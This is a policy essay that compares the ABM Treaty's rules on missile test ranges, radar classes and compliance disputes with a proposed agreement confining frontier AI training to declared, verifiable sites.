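# Missile test ranges as a model for confining frontier AI training to declared sites

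## Missile test ranges, AI training and the argument that links them

From 1972 to 2002 the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, could build against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. It had separate rules for testing and deploying these defenses. In April 1975 the United States fired its last Spartan and Sprint test interceptors from Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll where the treaty allowed such tests. That same month, a North Dakota complex built for the same two types of missile first became operational, according to the Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site's *Final Safeguard System Test Target Program (SSTTP) Flight* (2024). Unlike the test missiles, those in North Dakota would carry live nuclear warheads. The Army historian Lang (2017) writes in *SMDC History* that 30 Spartans and 70 Sprints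 were ready near Grand Forks by September. The Soviet Union had 64 nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002). The treaty allowed up to 100 interceptors in each of these two areas. The missiles at Kwajalein didn't count toward that ceiling because Article IV exempted agreed test ranges from the deployment limits.

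Under a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence, states would agree to train frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, only at declared sites. Data centers everywhere else could run the finished models freely. No such treaty exists, and the nearest written proposals differ from the test-range pattern in several ways.

### Missile defenses, tests and deployments

Under the treaty, an ABM system is one whose purpose is to stop strategic (long-range) missiles, or parts of them such as warheads, while they are in flight. In 1972 such a system consisted of radars to find and follow an incoming warhead, interceptor missiles to destroy it, and launchers to fire the interceptors. The American system, Safeguard, had one large radar to detect attacking missiles at long range and another to guide the interceptors toward them. Its Spartan interceptors were designed to destroy warheads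 above the atmosphere, and its Sprint interceptors to destroy them lower down. Both needed nuclear warheads because nobody could yet steer an interceptor accurately enough to hit its target directly.

The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* explains that the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses because they expected a strong defense on one side to push the other to build more offensive missiles to get through it. They also thought that a country open to retaliation would be slower to strike first.

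Testing an ABM system means trying out its parts to see whether they work. On June 10, 1984, for example, the US Army launched an interceptor from Meck Island at Kwajalein against a mock warhead launched from California, 4,500 miles away. The two collided head-on, and The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an Army account, calls this the first successful intercept by impact alone. Deployment means keeping weapons in place and ready for use. At Grand Forks, this required warheads on the missiles, radars linked to a command center in Colorado, and a workforce of 450 soldiers and about 1,500 civilians. Within weeks of the system becoming fully operational, Congress voted to close it, and its mission ended in February 1976. The United States had therefore gone eight years without a deployed ABM system when the Meck Island interceptor hit its target, but the treaty still allowed it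 to test.

The treaty separated testing from deployment more by location than by use. The Department of State (1972) explained to the president that an interceptor inside a deployment area counted toward the limit of one hundred even if it was there only for crew training. The deployment limits also covered the North Dakota site, although the Army intended to use it partly to gain experience with "installation, test, and operation", in the words of a plan that Lang quotes. This suited verifiers because a launcher's location, unlike its owner's intentions, can be photographed.

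The treaty did not provide for inspectors on the ground. Each party relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, and most of the evidence came from photographs. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes these systems as working from outside the other country's territory, and The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* treats "national technical means" as a euphemism for spy satellites. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or use deliberate concealment against them.

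Satellite images can be ambiguous, so the treaty also created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), a joint body with an American and a Soviet commissioner. The Department of State expected one side to raise a question about something its sensors had picked up, and the other to supply information to clear it up. The SCC met in Geneva at least twice a year, and its 1973 regulations kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish. *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), an American government paper in the CIA's files, credits this privacy with making the exchanges direct and frank, though that is the judgment of one of the two participants.

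### Training, inference and the machines that do both

An AI model consists largely of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. Training is computation that changes the weights. The model processes data, software calculates which small adjustments would have improved the result, and the chips apply them. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Inference is running the model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a question, without changing its weights.

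Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that includes inference. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt (called a rollout), and an update to the weights makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check each other's AI activities, observes that inference to generate data may make up a growing share of training. Where training begins and ends is therefore more open to dispute than the two definitions suggest.

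The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations its chips perform. The capacity of a data center is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts of power.

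The interconnect is the network that joins chips or servers within a data center. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates across it, whereas separate copies of a finished model can answer different users without communicating. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) therefore describes training as tightly coupled and hard to relocate. Inference is easier to spread over many places, though it works better close to its users.

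### The argument in four premises

The case for an AI version of the test range rests on these premises:

1. Rival states can agree on particular places and keep an activity to them.
2. They can tell that activity from the activities they permit elsewhere.
3. Nobody can carry it on unseen at some other place.
4. Confining the activity reduces the danger that worried the states to begin with.

If all of this holds for frontier training, states could confine it to declared training sites and lower the danger from AI without restricting inference. Later sections test the premises, all of which must hold for the argument to work. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that a state that wants to cheat on verification will try to get past the check least likely to catch it, so a set of checks is about as strong as its weakest one.

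The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on test ranges fairly easily in 1972 because the ranges already existed. The United States tested ABM systems at Kwajalein and at White Sands in New Mexico, the Soviet Union tested them near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, and each government controlled its own sites. An agreement on AI training would involve more parties. Private companies run much of the relevant computing, so a government that signed would have to bind companies on its territory. Baker and colleagues add that a state outside the agreement could misuse its own chips or rent them to a state inside it.

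The activities are harder to tell apart in AI, at least from a distance. An ABM test involves a launch and a flight, which another country's sensors may be able to track. A training run's most distinctive traffic stays on the data center's internal network, where outside surveillance cannot see it, as *How to Catch a GPU* notes. A verifier would probably need instruments at the site, such as a power meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops methods for recognizing training from a facility's electricity use, but tests them on simulated power readings for lack of real ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) acknowledges that software can currently distinguish training from inference by their computational signatures, but warns that the signatures may become more alike.

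However, a rule about training alone requires less verification than a rule about everything a data center does. Baker and colleagues reason that the verifier could establish how much computing went to development and how much to other purposes, then examine only the development, without having to confirm that each declaration of inference was accurate. They suggest that cloud providers could classify the computing, or that hardware could lock some chips into small groups that are impractical for training.

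Baker and colleagues treat hidden training at a known data center and training at an undeclared one as separate problems with separate checks. Missile defense installations were hard to hide because they were so large. The long-range radar in North Dakota was a building 128 feet high with 17 million pounds of reinforcing steel in it. A 10-megawatt data center is also hard to hide, but there are many others like it. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by the researchers Pilz and Heim of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, and describes it as probably an undercount. A 1-megawatt data center draws about as much power as a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. How much this matters depends on how small a site can be and still train a model that raises concern. Baker and colleagues think the activity worth overseeing takes thousands of high-end chips and several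 months.

States could agree on training sites and verify them perfectly, but still confine the wrong activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* traces the present focus on training to an assumption among regulators that dangerous capabilities arise mainly there. The assumption weakens if a model can become much more capable through extra computation during use, or through adaptation that takes little compute after its main training. Baker and colleagues also doubt that a frontier model has to run on a large scale to be dangerous, which would make leaving inference unrestricted a larger concession than it looks.

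### Where the comparison changes direction

The ABM Treaty mainly limited deployment. Both governments feared a defense that covered a whole country, so they restricted how many interceptors each could deploy and where. They made an exception for test ranges because neither wanted to give up the work done there, but they capped test launchers at 15 per country to keep the exception small.

Confining frontier AI training to declared sites would restrict the making of models but not their use. The equivalent missile treaty would let each country deploy any number of finished interceptors anywhere, as long as it developed new types only at Kwajalein or Sary Shagan. Nobody proposed such a treaty in 1972, and it would have defeated the purpose of limiting missile defenses.

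The change of direction affects what counts as evidence of a violation. An ABM launcher outside both a deployment area and a test range broke the treaty just by being there, whereas a rack of AI chips at an inference site becomes a violation only when somebody trains a frontier model on it. The treaty's rules for air-defense missiles and radars are a closer parallel, because they also required the verifier to judge what permitted equipment was being used for. Both countries could keep large numbers of these missiles and radars outside the ABM areas, but promised not to test them "in an ABM mode", meaning in ways that would count as an ABM test.

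It also affects the protection the rule gives. Each interceptor beyond the hundredth would have needed its own missile and launcher, so a limit on deployment directly held down the size of the defense. A trained model, however, is a file that its owner can copy to every inference site in the world. Confinement would therefore have to provide its protection before the model leaves the declared site, perhaps through safety tests or a ceiling on the size of training runs. Baker and colleagues' example of a useful rule would bring back a limit on use, because states would widely deploy a powerful model only after evaluating its risks to international security.

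The reversal is not complete, because the ABM Treaty also restricted some development. Neither party could develop or test ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles, even at a test range. Because neither country could see into the other's laboratories, the parties took the ban to begin when a component moved from the laboratory to field testing, according to the Arms Control Association. Missiles must eventually be tested outdoors to find out whether they work, but a training run can take place entirely inside one building.

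## How the ABM Treaty kept testing at named ranges

The ABM Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), exempted test ranges from its rule on deployment. Article III barred both countries from deploying ABM systems or their components except in two circular areas, each with a radius of 150 kilometers. One was centered on the national capital, and the other contained silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each area could hold up to 100 interceptors, 100 launchers and a limited set of radars.

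The two areas had to lie at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they couldn't combine to defend a whole region. A 1974 protocol reduced the allowance to one area per country. The United States kept its missile field in North Dakota and the Soviet Union kept Moscow, though each could switch once by giving notice during one of the treaty's five-yearly reviews.

Article II made these limits hard to evade by counting components that were under construction, undergoing tests, in repair or mothballed, as well as those ready for use. Without an exemption, every experimental launcher at Kwajalein or Sary Shagan would have violated Article III.

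Article IV exempted components only if they were "used for development or testing, and located within current or additionally agreed test ranges". A component had to meet both conditions, so an experimental launcher outside those ranges was not exempt, and neither was a launcher kept ready for combat at a test range. The same article capped each country at fifteen test launchers across all its ranges.

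Article IV did not limit the number of interceptors or radars at the ranges. A cap on interceptors would have been awkward because tests use them up, and the cap of fifteen launchers served much of the same purpose. Fifteen launchers can fire only fifteen interceptors at once if each holds one missile and reloads slowly. Article V ensured both conditions by banning launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time and systems for reloading them rapidly.

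| | At an agreed test range | In a deployment area | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, land-based ABM launchers | 15 per country, across all its ranges | 100 | None |
| Interceptors | No set number, for development or testing only | 100 at launch sites | None deployed |
| ABM radars | No set number, for development or testing only | Around the capital, up to six complexes; at a missile field, two large and 18 smaller radars | None deployed |
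| Sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based ABM systems | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Launchers that fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The bans in the last two rows covered development and testing as well as deployment, so the ranges were only ever open to fixed, land-based systems. The delegations had to work out what "mobile" meant. According to *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), a record of what they said during the negotiations, the Americans first said in May 1971 that the ban would rule out any launcher or radar that was not of a permanent, fixed type. They asked again in January 1972 whether the Soviet side agreed, and in April it replied that there was "a general common understanding on this matter". The parties also agreed that Article V ruled out testing an interceptor with more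 than one independently guided warhead.

The delegations left more room for argument about technology that nobody had built yet. They agreed that if ABM systems "based on other physical principles" appeared in the future, specific limits on them would be subject to discussion. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop missile defenses in space, announced a broad reading of the treaty. On this reading, the testing bans covered only the kinds of component that existed in 1972, and the United States could test newer kinds wherever it liked. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which argues for the broad reading, says the narrow one kept scientists from testing space-based rockets, or sensors to track enemy missiles, under real conditions. The narrow reading still allowed tests of new kinds of fixed, land-based systems. A perfect list of ranges would not have settled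 this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which technologies the testing bans covered.

### A list that only one side wrote

The treaty's text does not name any test ranges. On April 26, 1972, a month before the signing, the American delegation tried to make up for this by reading out a list of the current ones: White Sands and Kwajalein for the United States, and a range near Sary Shagan for the Soviet Union.

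It added that it understood test ranges to "encompass the area within which ABM components are located for test purposes". It took "additionally agreed" to mean that neither country would place ABM components at any other range until the two governments had agreed to add it. Ordinary radars could stand outside the ranges if they were of types used to keep tests safe or to take measurements.

The Soviet delegation replied on May 5 that the two sides had a common understanding of what ABM test ranges were, that "additionally agreed" was already clear enough, and that national means allowed each side to identify the current ranges. It accepted the point about ordinary radars but neither accepted nor corrected the three range names, so the only list of named ranges was the American one.

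The exemption in Article IV depended on whether the other government regarded a site as an ABM test range. A satellite photograph can show that a site has a radar, but not how the government regards the site. So although the Soviet answer has some logic, being able to see the ranges by satellite did not make a list unnecessary.

### The Kamchatka radar

Warheads from Soviet ICBM tests came down on the Kamchatka Peninsula, on the Soviet Union's Pacific coast. In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed a new radar there, which American officials identified as an ABM radar. Kamchatka was not on the American list of ABM test ranges.

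In a July 1979 compliance report, which appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the State Department reasoned that the ABM Treaty's exemption for testing covered only current or additionally agreed ranges. The Soviet Union might therefore have set up a new ABM range without agreement when it put an ABM radar on Kamchatka.

Two facts made this uncertain. In the 1972 exchange, the Soviet delegation had neither confirmed nor denied that the American list was complete. An older type of ABM radar also stood on Kamchatka, so the impact area might already have been an ABM test range when the treaty was signed. If so, it was a "current" range, and the Soviet Union could add a new radar to it without asking anybody.

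The Americans' own definition from April 1972 helped the Soviet side on this point. Under it, a range was the area where ABM components were located for test purposes, so an old ABM radar used in tests was enough to make the ground around it a range. The definition specified no map boundaries that would have ruled this out.

The department did not think the new radar mattered strategically, but the United States raised it with the Soviet side anyway, "to set the record straight". By 1979, intelligence agencies were passing possible problems to an interagency working group, which studied them and made recommendations, and the president decided whether to raise each one.

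The Soviet Union replied that a range with a complex of measuring radars had existed on Kamchatka on the day the treaty was signed, and that it was prepared to consider this a current test range under Article IV. This gave the radar a legal basis but left open how many other places the Soviet Union might later describe in the same way. The Americans therefore continued the exchange in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) until the Soviet side acknowledged that Kamchatka was an ABM test range, and that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan were the only ones in the Soviet Union. The commission also reached an agreement clarifying how a country could establish further ranges.

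### How a country could add a range

That agreement was part of an Agreed Statement that the two commissioners initialed on November 1, 1978. The physicists Gronlund and Wright explain in *The Alaska Test Bed Fallacy*, an article about American missile defense plans in 2001, that it let either country add a test range by declaring the site within 30 days of starting construction. The new range had to be consistent with the treaty's objectives and provisions, and the country could still have no more than fifteen launchers across all its test ranges.

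This was looser than the American reading of 1972, under which no components could go to a new range without prior agreement. In effect, each government now agreed in advance, on conditions, to the other's new ranges, and the other only had to send a notice, which could arrive after construction had begun. Both sides could accept this because a new range did not raise the limit on launchers. A country that opened a third range had to divide the same fifteen launchers among three ranges, so the number of ranges had little effect on how much of a defense it could assemble at them.

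The commissioners also settled which large radars belonged at a range, the kind of question that had come up over Kamchatka. The rules use a measure called potential, which is a radar's average emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square meters. A radar that emits an average of 30,000 watts through a 100-square-meter antenna has a potential of three million, the threshold the parties had chosen in 1972. The rules single out phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning the antenna. The two main radars of an ABM site at a missile field were of this type.

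Buchheim (1978), in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, the American commissioner's formal record of that day, applied the measure to radars built only to take measurements during weapons tests:

- A phased-array radar with a potential above three million could stand only at an ABM test range.
- A smaller phased-array radar that measured strategic missiles in flight could stand at an ABM test range or at a place where test missiles came down.
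- A smaller phased-array radar that did not measure such missiles could stand anywhere, and so could any radar without a phased array, as long as its purpose was consistent with the treaty.

After 1978, a country could put a modest measuring radar at a missile impact area without having to declare the whole area an ABM range. *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (1978) matched this for the Soviet side, and both governments began to apply the rules on the same day. The two sides would take any doubt about whether a radar was an ABM radar back to the SCC.

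Both countries kept air-defense equipment at their ranges, and an air-defense radar operating during a missile test can look as if it is taking part. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985) barred both countries from launching interceptors from a range, or strategic missiles toward it, while air-defense components there were operating. If a hostile or unidentified aircraft appeared during a test, the testing country could switch the components on, but it had to explain the event to the other country within thirty days.

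### The excess launchers at the Soviet range

The limit of fifteen launchers caused a smaller dispute. When the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union had more than fifteen at its ABM test range. It dismantled several during 1972, before the two countries had agreed on what dismantling required.

The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) worked on that question until June 1974. According to its declassified minutes (1974), the Soviet delegation telephoned the American delegation in Geneva at 10:30 p.m. on June 18 to say it had heard from Moscow. The commissioners met at 11, paused while the documents were typed, and initialed them in the early hours of June 19. They agreed not to tell the press what time they had met, in case the late hour led to speculation.

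There were separate procedures for ABM systems and offensive missiles, and such documents were exacting. Under the offensive procedures, for example, a country that had removed the doors and launch tube from an ICBM silo had to leave the hole open for six months before filling it with earth. The principle was that satellites should be able to detect any attempt to bring a launcher back into use, and that reactivating it should take about as long as building a new one.

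The procedures for ABM systems entered into force on July 3, 1974. The Soviet Union then notified the SCC that it had dismantled its excess test launchers in accordance with them. American intelligence indicated that several launchers did not fully meet the detailed requirements, which is not very surprising because the Soviet Union had dismantled them two years before the requirements were written.

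The launchers no longer worked, and the State Department judged that even restoring them would have had no strategic significance. The United States therefore treated the matter as inaccurate reporting and told the Soviet side that it expected future dismantling and notices to follow the procedures strictly. Nobody suggested that the Soviet Union was hiding a sixteenth launcher. The complaint shows how much weight the Americans put on the notices under a treaty that did not let them send inspectors.

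### What the gap in the list cost

American sensors found the radar at Kamchatka and officials worked out what it was, so the dispute did not expose the United States to a danger it had missed. But because Kamchatka had not been named as a test range, it was unclear whether the radar was legal. Three years passed between the radar's installation and the Agreed Statement that set out how to add a range. The United States also had to accept a range it had not listed, because it could not show that the place had been anything else in 1972.

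The dispute ended well mainly because little was at stake. The Soviet Union kept its radar, and the United States got a closed list and a procedure for changing it, which it valued more than the removal of one radar of no strategic importance. The older radar also gave the Soviet side a respectable explanation, and because the SCC met in private, neither government had to defend its position publicly during the talks.

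Another dispute in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's volume was harder to settle. On the day the two countries signed their 1972 agreement on offensive missiles, the American delegation announced its own definition of a "heavy" ICBM, which the Soviet side had refused to accept. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, a missile whose size worried the Americans but broke no agreed rule. The stakes were high this time, and the SCC could not resolve the question. The two governments settled it only by negotiating a definition into their next treaty, SALT II. In both cases one side had tried to fill a gap in the text with its own statement, which did not bind the other side when a dispute came.

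This history suggests that an agreement on AI training sites should name the sites in its text, have every party confirm that the list is complete, and mark each site's boundary on a map. A definition like the American one of 1972, which treated any place with test equipment as a range, would let a state claim the exemption for a data center by pointing to the chips already inside. A record of what stood at each site on the day of signature would have quickly settled the Kamchatka question.

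The procedure for new sites is harder to apply to AI training. Declaring a range within 30 days of starting construction was safe because the cap of fifteen launchers applied regardless of the number of ranges. If an AI agreement limited training to declared sites but did not cap their total computing capacity, each new site would increase what a state could train. The parties also could not spend three years on an ambiguous case, because an important training run may take only several months.

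### Fort Greely and the end of the treaty

A 2001 plan for Alaska showed that a government could broaden what counted as a "test" as well as add to the list of test sites. The administration of George W. Bush asked Congress to fund what it called a missile defense test bed, with five interceptor silos at Fort Greely, an inland base in eastern Alaska, and two on Kodiak Island, off the coast. Two more silos were planned for Kwajalein, for a total of nine, well below the ceiling of fifteen. The Pentagon also said that the test bed could serve as an "emergency defense" if a few missiles came from northeast Asia before a finished system was ready.

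Gronlund and Wright accept that the United States could lawfully have declared Kodiak a test range, but they argue that Fort Greely could not qualify because nobody planned flight tests from its silos. Interceptors launched there would have flown over land, which would have broken the safety rules for tests. Patricia Sanders, a deputy director of the Pentagon's missile defense agency, told the Senate that July that the agency did not intend to launch any interceptors from Fort Greely during testing.

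Sanders also said the silos would let the agency check the layout of a missile field that could fire a salvo, test communications between the parts of the system, see how fuel aged in arctic conditions, and rehearse maintenance. Gronlund and Wright reply that these are tasks for preparing a deployment site. They add that studying aging fuel does not require five silos and that a field that cannot launch a test salvo cannot prove that a salvo would work.

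Gronlund and Wright both worked at the Union of Concerned Scientists and opposed the plan, but government documents support their main point. In its decision to begin preparing the site, the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization described Fort Greely as a potential deployment location and the test bed as "a subset of the preferred alternative" from its earlier environmental study for deploying a national missile defense. According to Gronlund and Wright, that study had ruled out flight tests at the deployment site. Russia said it would consider the Fort Greely site a violation.

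The treaty ended before the parties had to decide the case. In July 2001, PBS (2001) reported that the Bush administration hoped to reach a new understanding with Russia before its program broke the treaty, but it did not reach one in time. Article XV let either party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, and Bush gave that notice on December 13, 2001. Kile writes in *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear* that the announcement was widely expected. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. In a statement published by the Acronym Institute, Bush said that the task now was "to develop and deploy effective defenses against limited missile attacks". Crews broke ground at the Alaska site a few days later, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

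The American ranges stayed open but lost their special status. With no limit on deployment, Article IV's exemption for them no longer had a purpose. The cap of fifteen launchers, the duty to declare new ranges and the bans in Article V also ended. The Pentagon was soon considering a sea-based radar in the Pacific for its flight tests. The treaty would have barred it from testing such a radar at any range. The Pentagon also planned to combine the silos at Fort Greely with its existing test equipment to form a working defense of the United States.

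## How the parties told an ABM test from other uses of a radar or missile

The rules on test ranges settled where each country could test ABM components, but both also needed to know what counted as an ABM test. Outside the ranges and deployment areas, both had many missiles and radars that served other purposes but could perhaps do part of an ABM system's work.

An air-defense system, which shoots down aircraft, consists of radars, launchers and interceptor missiles, like an ABM system, and differs mainly in what it can hit. Modern strategic missiles reach at least 7 kilometers per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), far faster than any aircraft. But the Soviet Union had a very large network of surface-to-air missiles, and American officials worried that it might adapt them to shoot at warheads.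 It could then have quickly gone far beyond the treaty's limit of 100 ABM launchers.

The Soviet Union's Hen House radars, which gave early warning of a missile attack, raised the same worry. In July 1970 the American delegation said that the radars had "significant ABM potential" because they could track warheads at great distances. It warned that the United States would regard any increase in the surface-to-air missiles defending the radars as inconsistent with an agreement, according to *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*.

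In Article VI of the ABM Treaty, both countries promised not to give equipment other than ABM components the capability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and not to test such equipment "in an ABM mode".

A flight test is easier to observe than a missile's capability is to judge from a photograph. The ban on tests also supported the ban on capability, because a country that secretly upgraded an air-defense missile would not know how well it worked against warheads without testing it. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner on the SCC from 1973 to 1976, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 that a country that cheated would probably end up with a less reliable system if it could not test in the best way.

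Article II of the ABM Treaty defined an ABM interceptor as a missile built and deployed for an ABM role "or of a type tested in an ABM mode". A single such test could therefore make every missile of that type count as an ABM interceptor, including those located where the treaty allowed no interceptors.

The United States applied this rule to two types of Soviet radar, the Flat Twin and the Pawn Shop, after the Soviet Union moved examples of both from the Sary Shagan test range to an electronics facility near Gomel. *National Security Decision Directive 313*, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, calls this a violation. The directive contains President Reagan's instructions for a 1988 review of the treaty. American officials said the Soviet Union had often tested these types in an ABM mode at Sary Shagan, so neither could be at Gomel for any purpose. The equipment was not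 operational when Americans visited in December 1987, but the officials still considered it a violation and wanted the Soviet Union to cut up or crush every part.

A rule that classifies equipment by type works when ABM equipment and other equipment are of different types. It would be hard to apply to AI chips, because the same type of chip can train a model or run one, so a single training run would reclassify every chip of that type in the world.

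### The American criteria of April 1972

The treaty does not define "tested in an ABM mode". On April 7, 1972, seven weeks before the signing, the American delegation explained how it understood the phrase. It wanted to stop both countries from testing other equipment for ABM purposes, while leaving them free to test ABM components and to test air defenses as air defenses. It gave examples of what would count:

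- **Launchers:** launching an ABM interceptor missile.
- **Missiles:** flying against a target that follows a path like a strategic missile's, flying in conjunction with a test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same range, or flying to an altitude that makes no sense for hitting the targets that air defenses face.
- **Radars:** measuring such a target as it reenters the atmosphere, or taking measurements in conjunction with a test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same range.

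The delegation exempted radars "used for purposes such as range safety or instrumentation". Instrumentation here means taking measurements during weapons tests.

Another country's sensors had some chance of detecting everything on the list, such as a launch, a flight path or a radar turned on during someone else's test. The exemption was harder to check because it depended on why the radar was operating.

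The American statement was also unilateral. The United States told the Soviet Union what it would object to, but the Soviet Union had not agreed to the criteria and was not bound by them.

### The SA-5 case

During 1973 and 1974 the United States watched Soviet ballistic missile tests and came to believe that a radar from the SA-5, a surface-to-air missile system, had tracked strategic missiles as they reentered the atmosphere on their way to an ABM test range. This closely matched one of the examples the United States had given in 1972.

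The State Department's 1979 compliance report, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's volume, considers two explanations for the Soviet Union's use of the radar. It could have been using the radar as an instrument to precisely measure its own missile tests, or it could have been working on missile defense, either by upgrading the SA-5 or by collecting data for a new system.

The department did not think the Soviet Union was close to upgrading the SA-5. An upgrade would have required many more tests of a significantly different kind, along with visible changes to other parts of the system, and the United States had seen no such changes. But the department considered the activity ambiguous under Article VI because it could have been the start of an upgrade.

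The United States raised eight compliance questions about the 1972 agreements, and Graybeal ranked the one about the SA-5 as the most important. The United States raised none of them in the SCC until a special session in early 1975. Graybeal defended the delay over the SA-5, comparing such a complaint to a chess move, which a player should make only after thinking about the next two.

The Soviet side replied that it had not tested any air-defense radar in an ABM mode. It added that the treaty did not limit the use of non-ABM radars for range safety or instrumentation, a position very close to the exemption in the American statement. Graybeal recalled that the Soviet side had mentioned that statement, and he admitted that it "may have hurt us". His successor, Robert Buchheim, remembered Soviet arguments that were consistent with American statements but did not refer to them.

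The United States could not blame only its own statement, because the Soviet delegation had already taken the same position in May 1972, during the exchange about test ranges.

Shortly after the United States raised the matter, it observed that the activity had stopped. This was consistent with both explanations, since a country caught starting an upgrade would stop, but so might one that could measure its tests with another radar and wanted to end the argument. The difference had become less important to the United States, because the Soviet Union could not complete an upgrade without more tests.

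### The radar classes of 1978

The SA-5 case showed that the American exemption covered any radar used for instrumentation, whatever its original purpose. In the Agreed Statement of November 1978, the parties limited the exemption to radars "constructed and used only as instrumentation equipment", as Buchheim and his Soviet counterpart Ustinov both put on record. An SA-5 radar could not qualify because the Soviet Union had built it for air defense.

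The specific provisions of the Agreed Statement were still secret in 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the two commissioners' remarks are an important source on it. The remarks describe four classes of instrumentation radar, distinguished by type, use and potential (power multiplied by antenna area).

Suppose that a country builds a phased-array radar with a 200-square-meter antenna, solely to take measurements during weapons tests. At an average power of 20,000 watts, its potential is four million, which is above the threshold of three million. The country can change the radar's class by changing its power, its use or its antenna:

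| Version of the radar | Potential | Where it may stand |
|---|---|---|
| Phased array, 20,000 watts | 4 million | Only at an ABM test range |
| Phased array, 12,000 watts, measures strategic missiles in flight | 2.4 million | At an ABM test range or where strategic missiles come down in tests |
| Phased array, 12,000 watts, measures only other weapons | 2.4 million | Anywhere, for a purpose consistent with the treaty |
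| Not a phased array | Any | Anywhere, for a purpose consistent with the treaty |

The first three versions could look identical in a satellite photograph because they have the same antenna. To tell them apart, a verifier would also need to know how much power the radar emitted and whether it took measurements while strategic missiles were in flight. The classes gave the two governments shared terms for arguing about a radar, but they still needed good intelligence.

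The commissioners also dealt with tracking unrelated to tests. They agreed that radars for early warning, following objects in space and checking compliance could track strategic missiles as part of their normal work. A missile might also cross the area watched by one of the many other radars both countries had, and the parties agreed not to treat this as tracking or as grounds for suspecting an ABM test.

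The United States later used the 1978 wording to defend the SMR, an American radar that moved from place to place at Kwajalein. Soviet officials had questioned the radar. The treaty banned mobile ABM radars, even at test ranges. According to Foreign Relations of the United States, the Americans answered that the SMR was only for instrumentation, so it was not an ABM radar and could move. The United States had built one SMR and dismantled it when its work was done.

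### Air defenses at the test ranges

The Standing Consultative Commission's 1985 understanding normally required air-defense components to be switched off during missile tests at the ABM ranges. This made verification easier, because the United States only had to find out whether a radar was on, instead of having to work out what it was doing during a test, as in the SA-5 case.

By 1988 American officials thought the rule was too narrow. Foreign Relations of the United States describes two Soviet practices that the rule did not cover. The Soviet Union operated ABM radars during surface-to-air missile launches, and it ran ABM and air-defense radars together when no strategic missile or interceptor was in flight. The American delegation was to tell the Soviet side to stop doing both.

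The first practice could have fallen under the American criteria of 1972, which included flying a missile as part of a test of an ABM radar. The 1985 understanding left a gap in its wording because it applied only to launches of strategic missiles and ABM interceptors. The accusation still deserves some caution, since it comes from instructions for an argument with the Soviet Union.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

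In July 1983 the United States began to question a large phased-array radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The two countries disagreed about the radar's purpose, which the treaty dealt with partly through rules on where a radar stood and which way it faced.

In 1972 the two countries agreed to deploy phased-array radars with a potential above three million only for certain uses. Such a radar could form part of an ABM system in a deployment area or at a test range. It could give early warning of an attack, but any new early-warning radar had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. It could also track objects in space or check treaty compliance, and the parties did not restrict its location for either use.

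The negotiators required early-warning radars to face outward because a similar radar in the interior might help defend the country around it. Large radars also took longer to build than the other parts of a nationwide defense, so an extra one could be a sign that a country was preparing to build the rest.

In 1988 American officials expected the Soviet side to repeat a proposal to sort radars into types by their measurable characteristics. The United States thought that comparing the features its sensors could detect would give "only ambiguous conclusions" about whether a radar was for ABM or early warning. It wanted instead to judge each radar together with the other systems it might work with.

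The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 kilometers from the nearest Soviet border and faced northeast across Soviet territory, toward a border 4,600 kilometers away. Its location and direction broke the ABM Treaty's rules for early-warning radars. An ABM radar there would also have broken the treaty, because the site was outside both the deployment area and the test ranges. The United States therefore did not have to prove which of the two it was, and called it "at least an early warning radar".

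The Soviet Union said that the radar was for tracking objects in space. This explanation would have made its location lawful, so the two sides had to argue about purpose after all. Foreign Relations of the United States sets out the American reply:

- The antenna's angle suited it to watching the horizon, as an early-warning radar must.
- It resembled other radars that the Soviet side had described as early-warning radars.
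- It filled a major gap in the Soviet Union's warning network.
- It would seldom have a chance to track satellites in medium to high orbits, and it could not follow the first orbit of any satellite then launched from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California.

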